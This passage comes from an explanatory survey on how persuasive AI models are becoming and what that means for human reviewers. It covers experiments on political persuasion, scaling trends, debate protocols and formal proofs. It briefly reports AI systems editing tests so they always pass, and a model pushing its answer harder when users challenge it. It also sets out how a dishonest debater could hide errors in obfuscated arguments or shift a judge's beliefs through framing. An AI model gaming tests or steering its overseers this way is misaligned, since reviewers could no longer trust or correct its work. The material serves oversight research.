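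Another version of the argument is that skill may give persuaders only a small advantage, because so much depends on luck and circumstance. Persuasion would then be closer to noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw, than to chess, where a few players can beat nearly everyone else. Politicians who triumph in one setting rarely do so again in a very different one, and a salesperson's results depend heavily on finding the right customers and trying often. Human persuaders do seem to be similar in skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimate that individuals within each group they tested differed only slightly once chance was taken into account. But AI did better than every group, so the narrow range among people does not mark the limit of the skill.

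### Whether people adapt to new tactics

Even if a new tactic works at first, people may learn to resist it. McGuire also developed the idea of inoculation, in which hearing a weakened form of an argument with a rebuttal helps people resist a stronger form later. Jones and Bergen cite studies in which teaching helped people evaluate informal arguments better and recognise false news stories. In their own work on the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human, those who played several times tended to improve.

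Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not protect people from being persuaded by it. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In their own experiments, people were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

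*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with facts and evidence. This tactic is more awkward to resist than flattery or false urgency, because someone who learned to distrust evidence would resist sound arguments as well as misleading ones.

Persuasion also fades over time. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the average effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect reviewers, because their verdicts take effect immediately.

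### What a ceiling would mean for reviewers

If persuasiveness levels off, persuasion will remain a problem for oversight but stop getting worse. Hackenburg and colleagues found that even small models can write messages as persuasive as those written by people, so reviewers may already be facing persuasion near its limit. If so, developers could measure the damage now instead of guessing how much more persuasive future models will be.

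A fairly small effect can still matter. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in politics, for instance in an election, the difference between 1 and 5 points can be highly consequential. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, concludes that governments may need to worry less about model size and more about targeting, repetition and dialogue.

Small effects can also change the verdicts of reviewers who are close to undecided. Suppose reviewers approve a wrong answer if they are more than 50% confident that it is right. If their confidence follows a bell curve with an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 10 points, 31% of them approve it. If a persuasive explanation raised everyone's confidence by 5.77 points, the average effect of one short political message, the false approval rate would rise to 53%. With an average confidence of 20%, the same shift would hardly matter,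 because almost nobody would be near the threshold.

In training, a small edge can add up over many comparisons. Under the standard formula for reward models, a style that adds 0.2 to an answer's score wins 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Over 10,000 comparisons it would win about 5,500, far too many to be explained by chance. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to favour the style, even though it had only slightly influenced each rater.

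A limit on how far AI can change political opinions may also not apply to technical work. Most people have held their views on issues such as immigration or affirmative action for years, but a reviewer reading an unfamiliar proof or a long program may have no view until the model supplies one. People seem to change their views more on less prominent political issues, which gives some support to this concern. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the advantage of AI over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

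A limit on AI persuasiveness would also not help reviewers catch errors that don't depend on persuasion, such as a hidden bug that passes their tests. These errors may become more common as programs grow longer.

Technical work often allows checks that politics does not. A reviewer can run a program, repeat a calculation or look up a citation, and a failed test can outweigh even a very persuasive argument. The risk is greater when the reviewer checks an answer by asking the model about it. MIT Sloan reports on a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to validate a model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. This finding alone does not show how often the consultants accepted a wrong answer. The article recommends validating AI output outside the chat, where the model cannot argue back.

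## The view that the way judging is organised matters more than persuasive skill

A third view is that the reliability of human oversight depends more on how developers arrange the judging than on how persuasive models become. If a skilled persuader does best by exposing errors, greater skill makes the reviewer's verdict more reliable. The erosion view and the levelling-off view differ on how persuasive models will become, but both mostly assume that a reviewer faces one model alone.

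Under the earlier scoring formula, quality plus k times persuasiveness, a second persuader could help. When two equally persuasive AIs argue for opposing answers, persuasiveness adds the same amount to both scores, so the better answer wins however large k is. This no longer holds if false answers are easier to argue for than true ones, so the third view depends on whether lying or honesty has the advantage in an argument.

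### Why a lie may be harder to defend than to refute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one AI's gain is the other's loss. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge in the original proposal automatically votes against a debater caught lying, so the best debaters should never lie.

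In one of the proposal's examples, two AIs discuss where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service.

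A debate between two AIs can be short because it follows a single line of argument. That line is still evidence about the arguments left out, since either AI would have chosen a better line if it had found one. The rules also don't force either AI to lie, because both may give the same answer.

People who use AI today usually have no opponent to challenge the AI's answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-advisor set-up, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody argues against it.

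### A dispute over 1,000 steps

Suppose two AIs, A and B, disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps, each of which applies a simple rule to the result of the one before. The judge can check any single step but has no time to check them all. Under a procedure that Irving and colleagues describe, A has to state the value after step 500 as well as the final result. If B's own calculation gives a different value at step 500, B disputes the first half. If the values match, B disputes the second half. Either way, the disputed stretch now has 500 steps, starts from a value both AIs accept and ends with one they dispute. A then states the value in the middle of that stretch, and the process repeats:

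1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds, A and B disagree about a single step, and the judge carries out that step to see who is right. A million steps would take only twenty rounds. A can choose where to put the error, but 1,000 correct steps can't produce a wrong result, however eloquent A is.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which A writes out the whole calculation at once and B points to one faulty step. For a calculation made of 1,000 simple logical operations, the judge reads only about 13 bits (yes-or-no symbols), ten to locate the step and three to check it.

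In theory, debate can settle any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes (a class called PSPACE). One example is working out perfect play in a long board game. This result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for real systems.

The example also assumes that B can do the calculation and that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe, and treat this as a question for experiments. In a simulation that includes chance events, a dishonest AI could also choose each event so that every step looks plausible while the overall outcome is extremely unlikely.

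They also acknowledge that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. But rewarding both AIs when they seem honest, which might look safer, could lead them to agree on a consistent set of lies.

### Errors that neither side can find

The main objection is that an honest AI may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after finding that people playing the dishonest side in practice debates could often construct such arguments.

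Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest AI claims that the number has no prime factors, and splits the argument into two parts, that there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest AI knows that at least one part is false, but cannot reliably tell which unless it can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because judges could learn to recognise arguments of this type. They found examples in ordinary physics questions that were harder to recognise.

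They also describe a general recipe for a dishonest AI. The AI supports its answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then adds more claims of the same kind. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains an error, but even the AI that wrote the argument can't locate it.

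Repeatedly halving such an argument works no better than checking one step at random. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and B has to guess which half contains it each time, B reaches the error with a probability of (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. The judge can barely distinguish the argument from an honest one of the same length, because the step checked is nearly always correct in both cases. When one AI claims that the argument is sound and the other claims that it contains an error somewhere, the judge may have little to go on except which AI sounds more credible, so persuasive skill matters again.

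Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if many steps are wrong. Suppose a 1,000-step argument fails only if at least 100 steps are wrong. Checking 30 steps at random would then expose a failed argument about 96% of the time. If a single wrong step would make the argument fail, 30 checks would find that step only 3% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough.

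One response is to make the AI write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. Under the approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a rater could give feedback on an entire contract after reading the same small number of sentences, however long the contract. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be too long even for the AI to write.

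### Estimating where an error might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change debate so that the objecting AI only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the error.

One AI, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person judges the last one directly. In each round the prover earns points if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with those from the round before, and in the last round if they differ from the person's verdict. The points depend on the size of the estimator's mistake, and the prover earns them only if it correctly said whether the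 probability was too high or too low.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error again among ten smaller claims, the estimator's mistake shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the error.

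The proof makes several assumptions. For an honest prover to win, its argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the probability of the whole. The prover also has to know the right answer to every claim it makes.

The estimator is supposed to need computing power comparable to the prover's. However, the proof's upper bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each round has few claims.

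The guarantee also holds only on average across many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

If a prover is right but has only an unstable argument, it loses. The method protects against false approvals by rejecting some correct work.

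### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems, that honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average. In this version, the objecting AI can win by showing that the argument depends too heavily on a few of its parts. Otherwise it picks one part at random for further debate, with odds that depend on the argument's structure.

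Suppose an AI claims that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 out of 99 do. If most papers don't support it, the AI must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random will reveal a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If the AI instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake overturns the majority, and the objector would have to check all 50. Under the rules, the AI loses for making such a fragile argument.

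Debate reduces the amount of judging by even more when each paper's reliability depends on further evidence of the same kind. With three such layers, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything in the bottom layer would mean judging about 970,000 items.

Arguments in which every step must hold are the worst case. Li and colleagues proved a limit for methods that can ask people for judgments but can't examine how people make them. Under this limit, if 1,000 separate human judgments must all be right, the objector and the judge together must check at least 900 of them to reach the correct verdict 95% of the time. The limit doesn't apply to the calculation example because B can redo every step without asking anyone. But each step in a long legal argument may need a person's judgment.

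A second AI may be unnecessary when an argument's conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They designed methods in which one AI answers questions about its work and the reviewer spot-checks a few of the human judgments behind it. These methods work if changing a small share of those judgments would not change the result. Developers could make results more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

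An AI can still influence the judge when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different true arguments can win the same debate, so an AI can choose evidence, framing and order that also affect what the judge believes about something else. For example, it could win a debate about whether a drug works by citing accurate studies that also make the manufacturer look good. In their mathematical model, small distortions did not change who won, but the extra information they conveyed could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Good rules may therefore protect the verdict but still let an AI influence the judge's other beliefs.

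### Checks that do not depend on opinion

Developers can also replace the reviewer's verdict with a check that no argument can influence. Li and colleagues describe rewards based on such checks, including numerical answers, test cases and machine-checked proofs, as a core driver of recent AI progress. But tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and AI systems sometimes cheat by editing the tests to always pass.

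A machine-checked proof can cover every case. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. This suits long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold. Even experts want such checks on their own work. According to Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with one proof, still had small doubts about it, and in 2020 challenged others to formalise it.

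A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. De Moura (2026), the chief architect of the Lean programming language, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct. The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns the original. It does not guarantee that the compressed file is smaller. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so someone still has to decide which properties are worth proving.

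Errors can also enter when someone translates a problem into formal language. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a tool that does this translation itself before developing a proof. If the formal statement is easier than the original problem, a valid proof of it will not solve the original. Someone who understands both versions needs to compare them.

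Measured outcomes can settle questions that proofs can't. For example, a developer can compare a sales forecast with actual sales. But outcomes may arrive too late to use in training, and some plans are too dangerous to test by carrying them out.

Most kinds of work combine parts that software or measurement can check with parts that need judgment:

| Task | What can be checked without relying on opinion | What people still have to judge |
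|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Whether repeating it gives the same result | Whether the inputs and method suit the question |
| Program | Whether it passes tests or meets a formal specification | Whether the tests and specification cover what users need |
| Mathematical proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Short-term forecast | Whether it came true | Which outcomes matter |
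| Research report | Whether the code reproduces the figures | Whether the analysis is fair and supports the conclusion |
| Legal contract | Whether dates, sums and cross-references agree | Whether the terms are clear and serve the client |

Li and colleagues use an example from social science to show why the last column matters. An AI could calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then build its report around the most surprising one. A reviewer who reran the code would reproduce every number, but the finding could easily be a coincidence. To catch this, the reviewer would need to know how many comparisons the AI made and why it reported that one.

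Debate could help with the parts that automatic checks can't cover. The paper on prover-estimator debate suggests requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for less precise ones. It also describes how a debate about a large code change could narrow to a fact that is easy to check. One AI claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the other defends the function by tracing its steps. They end up disagreeing about which version of a library the company's live system uses. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

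## Do newer and larger models persuade more?

Developers' need for debates, proofs and similar checks depends partly on whether models keep getting more persuasive. The evidence so far suggests that they do. When researchers give models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones persuade only somewhat better. Among commercial models, differences in post-training seem to matter more than differences in size.

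### Nineteen models in conversation

The largest study of the question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. Its three experiments included a total of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with one of 19 models, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The first conversations covered ten issues with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to change. Later conversations drew on another 697 issues.

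Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. When the researchers contacted people again a month later, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers measured a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. For the open-weight models, they calculated this by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^21 operations. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, more than 60,000 times as many.

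Most of the open-weight models received identical post-training on 100,000 everyday conversations. The other models kept whatever post-training their developers had given them.

| Models compared | Gain in persuasive effect per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
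| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

With identical post-training, larger models were clearly more persuasive. The figure of 2.9 points for single messages is per tenfold increase in parameters alone, so it is not directly comparable. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the data were consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a gain as large as in the other group. The slope was significantly lower than for the identically trained models. Because developers train each model differently, the experiment could not separate the effect of scale from that of post-training in this group.

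### Equal size, different persuasiveness

Four commercial models in the third experiment show how poorly size predicts persuasiveness once post-training varies:

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 points |
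| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 points |

Grok-3 was 0.4 points more persuasive than the older version of GPT-4o and 2.7 points less persuasive than the newer one. Based on compute alone, it should have been about 1.7 points more persuasive than either.

As far as outsiders know, the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in their post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points ahead, slightly more than the separate estimates in the table imply. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.5 points from scale.

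The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, but they found that the two versions argued differently. They had told each model to use one of eight approaches, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Under the facts instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and its lead over the older version grew.

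Claim density, the number of such claims in a conversation, accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. Post-training may therefore make a model more persuasive simply by making it give more information, although the extra claims tended to be less accurate.

### Training a model to change minds

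The same researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The researchers' second method used a reward model that predicted how far the listener's opinion would move, rather than how people would rate an answer. They trained it from a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations for which they had measured opinions before and after. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect.

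This selection added an average of 2.32 points for two open-weight models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's own persuasiveness, because a specially trained copy of GPT-4o chose its replies.

For commercial models the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between. They also think the method could be made stronger, since all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy and the reward model could never switch to a better one.

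The procedure closely resembles the earlier calculation in which a developer keeps the best of 16 answers, except that these researchers deliberately selected for opinion change. The experiment also shows that the procedure needs little data. At the hourly rate behind Barnes's $100 million estimate, 56,283 ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the persuading model itself, might achieve more. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used it to make a model with 3 billion parameters about as persuasive as much larger models. But the listeners were also language models. Forty-five people checked whether these simulated listeners changed their minds plausibly, but the study did not test the trained model on human listeners. This matters because Anthropic found in 2024 that models' ratings of persuasiveness did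 not match human judgments well.

In the British experiments, which used political conversations, knowing more about the listener made models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In other conditions, the training data or the reward model also included details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point.

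### What log-linear growth means over time

The British researchers checked whether persuasiveness flattens at larger scales by fitting a curve that allowed for flattening. It predicted the results no better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The study of single messages had slightly favoured a flattening curve, so conversations may differ from single messages, or persuasiveness in conversation may flatten only in models larger than those tested.

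The diminishing returns of log-linear scaling can sound like a plateau. However, developers have been multiplying their compute every year, and if they multiply it by the same factor each time, persuasiveness rises by the same amount each time:

Gain per year = 1.59 × log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows fourfold a year, the gain is 1.59 × 0.60, or about one point. Fourfold is now slightly too low. *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

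| Yearly growth in training compute | Gain in persuasive effect per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.63 points | 3.2 points |
| Fourfold | 0.96 points | 4.8 points |
| Fivefold (current estimate) | 1.11 points | 5.6 points |
| Sixfold | 1.24 points | 6.2 points |

At the current rate, AI models' persuasive effect would grow over five years by about as much as the whole effect of one short political message from an average-sized model.

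Growth in compute could slow. Epoch AI points out that the top developers' AI computing power has been growing faster than the world's total supply, partly because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their computing power can grow only as fast as the supply does. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if growth in training compute slowed to that rate, the yearly gain would fall to 0.63 points. On a log-linear trend, the gains would stop only if compute stopped growing.

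The larger uncertainty is which slope to use. The interval around 1.59 gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.5 points a year at fivefold growth. The slope for models with their developers' own post-training gives 0.2 points a year, with a range from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 1.3. Reviewers mostly deal with these models, so the second estimate is arguably the better one for oversight, but it is too uncertain to show whether persuasiveness is growing.

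Neither estimate includes improvements in post-training. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed in persuasiveness by about as much as three years of growth in compute would add. Post-training could also make future models less persuasive, for instance if developers trained them to make fewer claims or to volunteer the other side's arguments.

### Comparing one generation with the next

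Newer models usually combine more compute with different post-training, so comparing generations shows the combined effect. Anthropic made an early comparison in 2024 by asking people how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that persuasiveness rose with scale within model families and that Claude 3 Opus needed a well-designed prompt to match arguments written by people. Developers have since replaced every model Anthropic tested.

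*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The results are increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, relative to a comparison group, so they are not comparable with the shifts on a 0 to 100 scale above.

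In the first experiment, in August 2025, the models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a video campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. An earlier study in a similar setting, by an overlapping team, had found no clear difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign material. Models therefore seem to have become more persuasive since Claude 3.5.

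The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models from three of the four developers. Its results are hard to compare with the first experiment's because the design changed. In August, everyone in the minimum wage group heard arguments against the increase, whatever their own view. In November, each person talked to a chatbot that argued against their own view. This change probably affected the results. Grok 4 was tested both times, and its effect on the minimum wage question fell from 12.7 points to 10.7.

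Grok 4 can serve as a rough yardstick for the others. On the minimum wage, the other models' leads over it were:

| Developer | Model in August | Lead over Grok 4 | Model in November | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 points | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 points | Gemini 3 | 2.9 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 points | GPT-5 | 3.8 points |

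All three leads grew, and they grew on immigration too. This suggests that the newer generation was a few points more persuasive. But the margin of error on each change is up to about 5 points, so no single change is conclusive. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also smaller and cheaper than Google's best model at the time, so part of Google's gain may come from comparing different classes of model.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, compared with 10.6 in the earlier British study for models given the same instruction to present facts and evidence. Some of the 3.3-point difference is probably because champion debaters chose issues they could argue well for the newer experiments, and because a typical conversation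 lasted 14 minutes instead of nine.

Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best performer in one of the two sets of newer experiments, and the Claude Sonnet models had the largest overall effects in the other. In November 2025, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 was larger than any gain between generations in the table, so a model's developer may matter as much as its age.

### A disagreement about facts and evidence

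Chen, Kalla and Le also reused word for word the British study's instruction to present facts and evidence, but could not reproduce the instruction's advantage. Averaged over all the models, it worked about as well as a plain instruction to persuade. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it made OpenAI's models much less persuasive. GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points with the plain instruction to 11.0 with the facts instruction. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar but smaller drop.

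To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with how much people were persuaded. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 made many of them under the plain instruction. But a model may suggest a petition because the person already seems convinced, so the calls to action may not have changed any minds.

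The experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues support the idea that information helps persuade people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the researchers told every AI persuader to rely on information, so they could not test whether a model did better without that instruction. The British study covered 707 issues and Chen, Kalla and Le only two, so its average is more trustworthy for politics in general. Its models were older, though, and a prompt that worked best for GPT-4o may make GPT-5 less persuasive.

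The disagreement also makes the measured trend depend on which instruction each model receives. Anyone who tested GPT-4.1 with the plain instruction and GPT-5 with the facts instruction would conclude that OpenAI's models had become less persuasive. If they swapped the instructions, GPT-5 would seem far more persuasive than GPT-4.1.

### Whether ordinary preference training has this effect

The argument that persuasion will wear down human judgment depends on ordinary preference training, in which any gain in persuasiveness is a side effect.

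Dalmiere and colleagues come closest to testing this, in a study of 835 people in the US. They trained an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters in three stages. They first used web pages about conspiracy theories, because the model otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, using a method closely related to direct preference optimisation. Participants read texts on ten political issues, which came from one version of the model, GPT-4 or a neutral source.

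The imitation stage made the model more persuasive, raising average opinion change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's agreement scale. After preference optimisation it was 0.185, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

This does not show that preference training is harmless. With groups of about 175 people, the true effect of the last stage could plausibly be between −0.05 and +0.06, and the upper end is more than half the gain from imitation. The preference pairs also came from the same data as the imitation stage, so they may have added little new information. A supplementary analysis in the paper estimates that preference optimisation made the model less persuasive at every starting opinion examined, which is hard to reconcile with the group averages.

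More importantly, the preferred argument in each pair was the one that had moved a reader's opinion further, so the study tested another way of deliberately training models to persuade. It included no model trained on raters' ordinary preferences.

The stages also worked differently from those in the British study, where imitation did almost nothing and selection with a reward model helped. This may be because the British models could already hold a normal conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just been trained to write conspiracy web pages. Imitating short arguments may mainly have taught it to argue for the assigned claim, much as the larger models in the single-message study persuaded more because they stayed on topic.

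The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is still the best hint that ordinary post-training can make a model much more persuasive, since OpenAI released both as general-purpose assistants. But nobody outside the company knows whether preference training caused the difference.

### What developers measure

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of its most serious risks. An early version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion.

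In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other areas. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had even disappeared from the list of risks for further research. Fortune (2025) quoted another critic, who called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An AI safety researcher, whom Fortune did not name, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clear-cut danger than help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

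Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later by adding harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and reports testing Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. The category is still in the misuse section of the April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic also has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

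Researchers outside the companies have also tested whether models are willing to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT and Claude models now refuse almost all requests to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro accepts nearly all of them. These refusals offer little protection on ordinary subjects. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, every model agreed to argue its assigned side in every conversation.

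The measures developers have described mostly address people using a model to manipulate the public. But a model could win approval for its own faulty work without a malicious user and without breaking any rule on political campaigning. In *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the British study, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that helped run the study, calls for monitoring persuasion-related behaviour in future models. It expects gains in persuasiveness to come from larger models, and perhaps more from better post-training.

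### What would settle the trend

To measure the trend properly, researchers would need to run the same experiment on each new generation of models, with the same issues, kind of participants and conversation length. They would also need to include one old model every time, as Chen, Kalla and Le did with Grok 4, to detect changes in the participants or the setting. They should give each model several instructions, because the one that works best for an older model may work poorly for its successor.

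Such experiments have to be large. The log-linear trend predicts a 1.1-point gain from one year of growth in compute. If people's final answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after researchers allow for their starting opinions, an experiment would need about 5,200 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. For models three years apart, about 580 people per model would be enough. Comparing models that are several years apart therefore needs far fewer participants than testing every release, but it depends on developers keeping the old models available.

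Finding the cause would require help from developers. They could test one model before and after each stage of post-training, with the same instructions and enough people to detect a difference of a point or two. If opinion change rose after a stage that used only raters' ordinary preferences, that would be direct evidence that training on approval makes models more persuasive. To test for a ceiling, developers could deliberately train successive generations to persuade. If models with much more compute and better persuasion training were no more persuasive than the generation before, that would strongly support the view that persuasiveness is levelling off.

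## Is human ability a ceiling?

The evidence up to 2025 fitted fairly well with a ceiling at human ability, where AI models would match the best human persuaders and then stop improving. In experiments published in 2026, however, AI changed more minds in written conversation than champion debaters did. Its lead seems to have come from writing much more in the same time, so the result does not settle whether AI also argues better.

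### Rough equality until 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared AI directly with human persuaders. A search of five databases up to May 2025 found 112 separate records, but only seven studies met the criteria. Those seven supplied 12 comparisons, with 17,422 participants in total, and used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

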